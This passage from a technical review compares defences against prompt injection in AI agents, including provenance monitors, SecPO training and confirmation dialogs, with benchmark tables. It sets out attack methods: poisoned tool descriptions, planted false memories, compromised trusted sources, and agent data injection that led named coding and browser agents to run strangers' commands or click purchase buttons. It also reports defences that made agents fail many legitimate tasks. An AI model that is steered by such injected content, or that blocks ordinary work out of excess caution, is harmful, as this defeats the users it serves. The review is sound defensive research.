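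| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60.0 / 88.1 | 0 / 100 | 13.3 / 100 | 33.3 / 96.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0 / 88.1 | 0 / 100 | 3.3 / 99.5 | 11.7 / 94.1 |

CaMeL's perfect security score is uninformative here because its utility was zero, and an agent that did nothing would get the same scores. Li and colleagues attribute the zero utility to CaMeL's fixed program, which fits the argument that realistic tasks need replanning. This may not be the whole explanation, though. A program could include the condition in the shoe task from the start, so one would expect CaMeL to complete at least an occasional task. Missing policies could also have contributed to the zeros. *AutoDojo* did not run CaMeL on AgentDyn because of the policies CaMeL would need.

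Progent and DRIFT, which can adapt, did better. Progent still failed most tasks because it had trouble assigning the right permissions among so many tools, and its errors accumulated until it blocked almost everything useful. DRIFT kept more than half of the undefended agent's utility on every model, but its checks still depend on an initial plan.

Li and colleagues did not test PACT or FIDES, and Fan and colleagues did not use AgentDyn. PACT lets the model replan freely, so it should avoid CaMeL's main problem, but it might still block the last step of a task. *AutoDojo* classifies only 18 of the 60 requests as fully specified, while 30 leave a parameter open and 12 leave the action open. If the open parameter is a recipient, path or web address that the agent must find in untrusted data, PACT's default rule will block the call.

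### Training the model to resist injections

SecPO, a rival approach that Chen and colleagues published in October 2026, trains the model itself to do what the user asked and ignore instructions in data marked as untrusted. It builds on DPO, a common method that shows a model two responses to the same input and trains it to prefer one.

Let x_inj be a user's task together with data that contain an injection, and x_clean the same input without the injection. The preferred response y_w does the user's task, and the other, y_l, follows the injection. SecPO minimises

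−log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x_inj) / π_undef(y_w | x_clean)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x_inj) / π_undef(y_l | x_clean)] ),

where π_θ is the model in training, π_undef is the original, undefended model, σ is the logistic function and β controls how closely the new model must stay to its reference.

DPO's formula is the same except that it uses x_inj throughout, so it keeps the new model close to how the old model responded to injected text, which is the behaviour the training is supposed to remove. SecPO compares the new model with how the old model responded without an injection.

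Chen and colleagues combined this with training on strong attacks. For each example, an attacking model wrote eight injections and refined them over 30 rounds, and the best of the 240 attempts went into the training data. They ran this search against a small Llama model, then reused the injections to train Qwen3.6-27B. The training examples included no agent runs.

The table compares that model with the original, undefended version and with Meta-SecAlign, which was trained using DPO and weaker attacks. DTaP is a set of 1,838 attack cases from 12 areas, including medicine, finance and coding.

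| Test of Qwen3.6-27B | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |
| AgentDyn tasks completed | 71.7% | 76.7% | 71.7% |
| Fixed AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Fixed AgentDyn attacks that succeeded | 22.0% | 4.8% | 0% |
| DTaP attacks that succeeded | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| AgentDojo cases broken within 800 attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |

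On AgentDyn, the SecPO model completed 43 of the 60 tasks, as many as the undefended model. With so few tasks, its true completion rate could be between 59% and 83%, so the test could miss a modest loss. The result is still far better than that of any system-level defence in Li and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, Gemini or Claude, where even DRIFT lost between 15 and 27 points. Because the studies used different models, the relevant comparison is the loss from each undefended baseline, not the final score.

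The last row of the table reports the most demanding test. The attacker succeeded in 7 of 80 cases, compared with 65 for the undefended model, and the average cost of a successful attack rose from $0.88 to $34.90. None of the 80 cases came from AgentDojo's banking tasks. An average of about $35 per successful attack is still a serious threat to a company whose agents handle valuable accounts.

Many of the attacks that still succeeded presented an unauthorised action as a necessary part of the user's task. In one, a project's README file listed extra code that the agent supposedly had to write before the tests would pass. Chen and colleagues also warn about false information that contains no instruction, such as an invented bug report that leads an agent to install a malicious package. The false address in the billing example is of this kind. A model trained to ignore commands could still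 use the address because it isn't a command, but a monitor could block it because it came from the vendor's page.

SecPO also needs some provenance information, because the software has to put untrusted data in a separate role. The training teaches the model to respect that role, which addresses the weakness that Ye and colleagues found in ordinary role tags. Chen and colleagues say their model can work alongside any system-level defence and argue that real systems need several layers. A trained model could follow fewer injections, and a monitor could limit the damage from those it does follow.

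Marking untrusted text is much less effective if the software only prompts an ordinary model to be careful with it. *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (2026) tested this with GPT-5.4 and skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and code. After each skill ran, the software marked the files the skill had changed as untrusted and prompted the agent to check their contents against the user's request. The number of successful attacks fell from 97 to 68 out of 115. However, the agent also became more hesitant, and the share of checks passed on 72 legitimate tasks fell from 86.7% to 56.3%.

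### InjecAgent and the seven-day trial

Fan and colleagues also tested PACT on InjecAgent, an older benchmark of single-step attacks. PACT and CaMeL blocked all 1,598 attack calls. FIDES blocked all 510 calls meant to cause direct harm but only 578 of the 1,088 meant to steal data.

Without a defence, every attack counted as successful, which suggests that the test passed the attack calls directly to each monitor instead of having a model generate them. The results are therefore only weak evidence about agents. Fan and colleagues also don't report utility for InjecAgent, so a monitor that refused every call would have matched PACT's score.

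A smaller test used 25 new scenarios from areas such as healthcare, online shopping and smart homes, with contracts written independently of the scenarios. PACT allowed all 14 legitimate actions and blocked all 11 attacks. FIDES and CaMeL also blocked every attack, but FIDES allowed only five of the legitimate actions and CaMeL only two.

In their test closest to everyday use, Fan and colleagues ran PACT for seven days, covering 280 calls to 15 tools. PACT blocked all 13 attacks and none of the 267 legitimate calls. These results are good, but the trial was too small to establish a low error rate. Blocking all 13 attacks is consistent with a true miss rate as high as about one in five. The evidence on false alarms is stronger, because a true rate much above 1% would probably have produced at least one.

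The lack of false alarms in the trial also differs from the results on AgentDojo, where PACT lost up to a quarter of the tasks that the undefended agent completed. The calls in the trial may have been more routine, or the contracts may have fitted the tools better. Fan and colleagues warn against treating the trial as a comprehensive field study.

### What the checks cost

PACT's check adds almost no delay, because a call to a language model usually takes thousands of times longer. Of 100,000 checks, 99% took less than 272 microseconds, and the monitor handled between 13,600 and 18,000 checks per second.

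*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that existing tracking methods add substantial delays. It attributes the delays to methods that run a model several times or replace data with variables. Both conclusions can be right, because finding labels may take much longer than comparing them. PACT's 272 microseconds cover only the comparison, and any language model it consults about an unclear origin would add its own delay.

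Writing contracts takes more effort. For the seven-day trial, setup took 75 minutes, or five minutes per tool. At that rate, a company with 300 tools would need 25 hours, plus more whenever a tool changed. Software can write the contracts, as it did for AgentDojo, but it relies partly on each tool's description, which is risky if an outsider wrote the tool. *PACE* (2026), a later provenance monitor, is intended for agents whose planner sees descriptions written by an attacker.

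### Use in products

PACT's guarantee depends on an agent framework that preserves provenance. The framework would have to attach an origin to every tool result, keep it as values pass between steps and summaries, and let the monitor stop any call. Adding PACT to a framework that passes plain text between these stages would require changing the framework too.

There is little evidence from products. PACT's evaluation used research code, and none of these tests shows whether any widely used agent framework ships with labels for individual values. Some of the coding agents that Dabirsiaghi tested discard even typed roles, a more basic form of provenance, during compaction. The agents that keep these roles would still need another record to show that an address in a tool's message originally came from a vendor's page.

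## Which attacks succeed even when every origin is tracked correctly?

Many of the attacks described so far work because the software loses track of where a value came from, as when the vendor's address passes through the extraction tool. Other attacks succeed even when every label is correct, because the harm depends on something the labels do not record, such as which tool the agent chose or whether a statement is true.

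Fan and colleagues exclude two such attacks from PACT's guarantee. In one, the agent calls a dangerous tool with trusted arguments. In the other, harmful text fills an argument that is allowed to carry outside content. Correct labels also don't stop an attacker who takes over a source the company has good reason to trust.

### A harmful tool with trusted arguments

Suppose the company in the billing example has two tools that can change the address. `deploy_config` changes one service and keeps a backup, while `force_config` restarts every service and keeps none. If an attacker gets the agent to use `force_config`, both arguments can still pass their checks, because the service's name comes from the user and the address from the inventory. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) calls this a tool-choice deviation, in which an agent uses a risky tool even though a safe one is available and sufficient.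 The paper's attack plants a false preference in the agent's memory to cause this deviation.

Attackers can also exploit tool descriptions. According to *ToolTweak* (2025), agents most commonly choose tools based on their names, descriptions and argument lists, all of which outsiders may write. *ToolFlood* (2026) reviews attacks that reword a description so that agents choose the attacker's tool more often. Its own attack fills the agent's shortlist with the attacker's tools, so the model never sees the legitimate ones. In *Subverting Tool Arguments* (2026), poisoned descriptions changed both the choice of tool and the value of an argument. They succeeded an average of 95.32% of the time on one benchmark, and the detectors tested did not lower that rate.

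Correct labels could stop part of this last attack. If the software labels text from a tool's description as EXTERNAL, PACT will refuse a recipient or path taken from it. But PACT does not check why the agent chose the tool, and Wang and colleagues argue that provenance should record this too. FIDES does check the label on the choice of tool, but the model reads the descriptions before it does anything else. Labelling them as untrusted would therefore make the context untrusted from the first step and block every call that needs a trusted context.

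A simpler control is to remove the tool. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends an allow-list enforced by a gateway between the agent and its tools, because an agent cannot call a tool that is unavailable. For the billing update, the list would include `deploy_config` but not `force_config`. Removing the dangerous tool doesn't help if the task needs it. Showing the model trust labels cannot replace this control, because a wrong label can mislead the model. In *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026), attacks through tool descriptions succeeded slightly more often when labels marked the malicious tools as trusted.

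### False text where outside text is allowed

A user asks the agent to email the finance team a summary of the vendor's page. The page falsely claims the vendor has raised its prices, and the summary repeats the claim. The recipient comes from the user and the body from the web, as the user intended, so PACT allows the email. The finance team may then approve an inflated invoice.

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, measured how plain false statements in an agent's long-term memory affect its accuracy on LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories. The false statements contained no instructions, made up 1.2% of the stored text and were correctly labeled as untrusted. Accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. A filter that caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test accepted all 360 false memories, because nothing in their wording distinguished them from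 true ones.

The memory system also used the labels to rank memories, scoring each by a weighted sum of its similarity to the question and the trust in its source. The labels made no measurable difference because, at the default setting, trust could outweigh a difference in similarity of at most 0.175, and the attacker gained 0.32 by wording the false memories like the questions.

Giving trust more weight raised accuracy from 32% to 70% in a test where most untrusted memories were harmless. But when the right answers also came from untrusted sources, the system retrieved none of them for any of 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%. Karunanidhi concludes that no weight works in both situations and suggests reserving a limited number of places for untrusted memories, but did not build this. The results come from one system, made by Karunanidhi's own company, but they are unusually good evidence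 on this point because the labels were right and the attack was deliberately simple.

Reviewers can catch false text by checking its content against information from elsewhere. They could compare the claimed price rise with the contract or ask the vendor through a known contact. Provenance can show which claims need this check.

### A trusted source that someone has compromised

Suppose an attacker steals an administrator's password and changes the billing address in the company inventory. The agent looks up the address, which receives the label ⟨{`inventory`}, TOOL_OUTPUT, ∅⟩. The label gives the correct origin, so a sink that accepts inventory addresses will accept the false address.

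Authenticating sources stops someone from impersonating the inventory, but here the false entry comes from a genuine account. A record that reveals tampering would also miss the problem, because, as *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out, it can show whether an entry has changed but not whether the content is harmful. The paper recommends version history, expiry and rollback for agent memory, and these would also help the company repair its inventory. To prevent the first bad update, the company would need a second source that the same password cannot change.

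The damage a compromised source can do depends on its authority. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, relabelling 10% of sources as the user's own history let no attacks through, because consequential actions still required the user's confirmation. Forged confirmations did let attacks through.

Tools can also be compromised. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) tested tools that had valid digital signatures but contained hidden malicious code. A signature identifies the publisher but does not show what the code does. One tool reads text from scanned documents by sending them to an approved outside service. It kept a salary sheet from an earlier call and added it to a later request that should have contained only an invoice.

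Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, which limits where a tool may send data, blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted address in every trial. But it never stopped the tool from sending out the salary sheet, because the destination was on the approved list. A label computed from the current call would also miss the leak, because it would cover only the invoice. Strictly speaking, the salary sheet's origin is lost, but this happens inside the tool, where the agent's software can't track it.

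Aun and colleagues address this by limiting the data the tool holds. For each call, their system starts fresh copies of the tool that have never held user data. Each copy receives only data that its destination may see, so hidden code has nothing else to leak. They detected no unauthorised disclosure in 153 attack runs, while attacks succeeded in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs under the alternatives they tested. The system protects only secrecy, so a compromised tool could still return a false billing address.

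### Which harms depend on origin?

Fan and colleagues tested PACT on Agent-SafetyBench, which covers many harms besides prompt injection. PACT blocked 658 of 881 unsafe cases (74.7%) and allowed 277 of 705 legitimate ones (39.3%).

| Type of harm | Unsafe cases | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Property loss | 121 | 90.1% |
| Loss of availability | 125 | 89.6% |
| Harmful code | 68 | 88.2% |
| Legal or ethical violations | 186 | 78.0% |
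| Physical harm | 110 | 70.9% |
| Data leakage | 136 | 65.4% |
| Misinformation | 135 | 48.1% |

The baseline for these rates is 60.7%, the share of legitimate cases that PACT also blocked. It blocked property loss about 29 percentage points more often than legitimate actions, but misinformation about 13 points less often. These results therefore give no evidence that PACT detects misinformation, and many of the misinformation cases it blocked may have failed its checks for unrelated reasons. The comparison is rough, because Fan and colleagues do not divide the legitimate cases by type of harm.

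The pattern fits what PACT checks, because financial loss and harmful code often depend on who supplied an account number, path or command, while a false statement can do harm whatever its source. The low score for data leakage probably has a different cause. PACT ranks data by trust but does not record who may read it, so a secret typed by the user can pass into a message body. FIDES and SPA label data by secrecy as well as trust.

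Argument roles gave PACT no clear advantage over FIDES on this benchmark. FIDES blocked 72.0% of unsafe cases and 57.9% of legitimate ones, a 14-point gap, the same as PACT's.

### Agent data injection

A tool result often mixes facts that the service supplies with text that strangers write. A comment on the software site GitHub, for instance, has an author name set by GitHub and a body that anyone can write. In an agent data injection, the body imitates the formatting of the surrounding data, and the model mistakes part of it for a separate comment by a trusted author. The injected text doesn't have to tell the model to abandon the user's task.

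Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, introduced the attack in July 2026. The researchers, from Seoul National University, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the company Largosoft, demonstrated it on several products:

- Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser clicked a purchase button after a product review imitated the description of a harmless one.
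- Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI ran a stranger's command because they attributed it to a project maintainer.
- The same three coding agents accepted malicious code after its description imitated the result of a review that had never taken place.

These demonstrations show that the attack can work but not how often. Choi and colleagues measured success rates by giving six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 157 short tests. The attack succeeded 31% to 43% of the time on data in JSON, a common format for structured data, and 33% to 100% of the time on web pages. The imitation did not have to be exact, because a model infers the structure of a text instead of applying strict rules as a parser does.

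They also added 108 of these attacks to AgentDojo and ran them against an agent that used GPT-5.2. Without an added defence, 49.1% succeeded, compared with 0.2% of ordinary injected instructions. The table shows the results for that agent and for three of the defences they tested.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random tags on field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
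| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, including implicit influence | 0% | 36.5% |

CaMeL's normal version let 23.1% of attacks through, almost as many as CaMeL without any policy (25.0%). Choi and colleagues traced this to a bug that dropped the origin label when the quarantined model extracted a value, so those attacks succeeded because the origin was lost. The strict version shows that tracking can stop these attacks, but with it the agent failed nearly two-thirds of legitimate tasks. The tests used models from late 2025, and newer models may respond differently.

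The Hacker News reported in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack. Choi told the site that the team knew of no released or planned fix, and there were no public reports of real attackers using it.

### Which labels would help?

Agent data injection is a borderline case because the software can record the correct origin while the model acts on a false one. For example, the software parses a stranger's comment as a single comment, but the model reads it as two, one of them apparently by a maintainer.

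A single label for the whole result would mark every comment as EXTERNAL, so a rule requiring USER trust for commands would block a genuine maintainer's fix along with the forged one. With a separate label for each field, the software can trust the author field and distrust the body. *Causality Laundering* (2026) warns that this works only if someone sets the trust of each field, because otherwise every field inherits the label of the whole result.

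Correct field labels don't prevent an attack if the monitor only compares values. In the shopping attack, the review reuses the identifier of the real purchase button. PACT's resolver would match that identifier to a genuine field, even though the review led the model to choose it. The software also has to connect the model's choice to the parsed record. Before the click, it could look up the identifier and find that the model had selected a purchase button when it intended to read more reviews. For a maintainer's fix, the model could name a comment, and the software would take both the author and the command from that comment's record. A forged comment has no record of its own. Choi and colleagues did not test this design.

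Random identifiers achieve some of the same effect. ChatGPT Atlas resisted the shopping attack because it gives page elements identifiers that an attacker cannot easily predict. In the tests on web pages, random identifiers reduced the attack's success rate to zero, but the rate rose to between 60% and 100% when the attacker guessed the identifiers correctly. Random identifiers also failed when the agent processed a whole list, for example when it included a forged transaction in a total. An ordinary program that added up the parsed records would ignore the forged transaction.

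The software must also read the trusted field from a source the attacker can't write to. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes a flaw in GitHub Copilot's browser, since fixed, that let a page report its own address. A label based on that address would have named whatever site the attacker chose.

### What should a confirmation show?

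All the coding agents that Choi and colleagues attacked asked for the user's approval before running a command. In one demonstration, the request repeated the agent's mistaken belief that a maintainer had suggested the command. Claude in Chrome asked permission to click but did not identify the button. To be useful, a confirmation request has to show facts from the software's records, not the model's explanation.

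Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested this kind of confirmation with 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions about an agent's proposed actions. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the attached file contains raw invoice data. The volunteers saw one of four versions of the confirmation, with 20 people per version. The last two versions contained the same facts.

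| What the confirmation showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, linked to the proposed action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. The benefit of linking the same facts is uncertain. The adjusted estimate is 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions even with either of the two most detailed versions.

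Such a confirmation could expose agent data injection because it would show the comment's real author or the button's real function. It would help much less against a compromised inventory, because it would correctly show that the false address came from the inventory.
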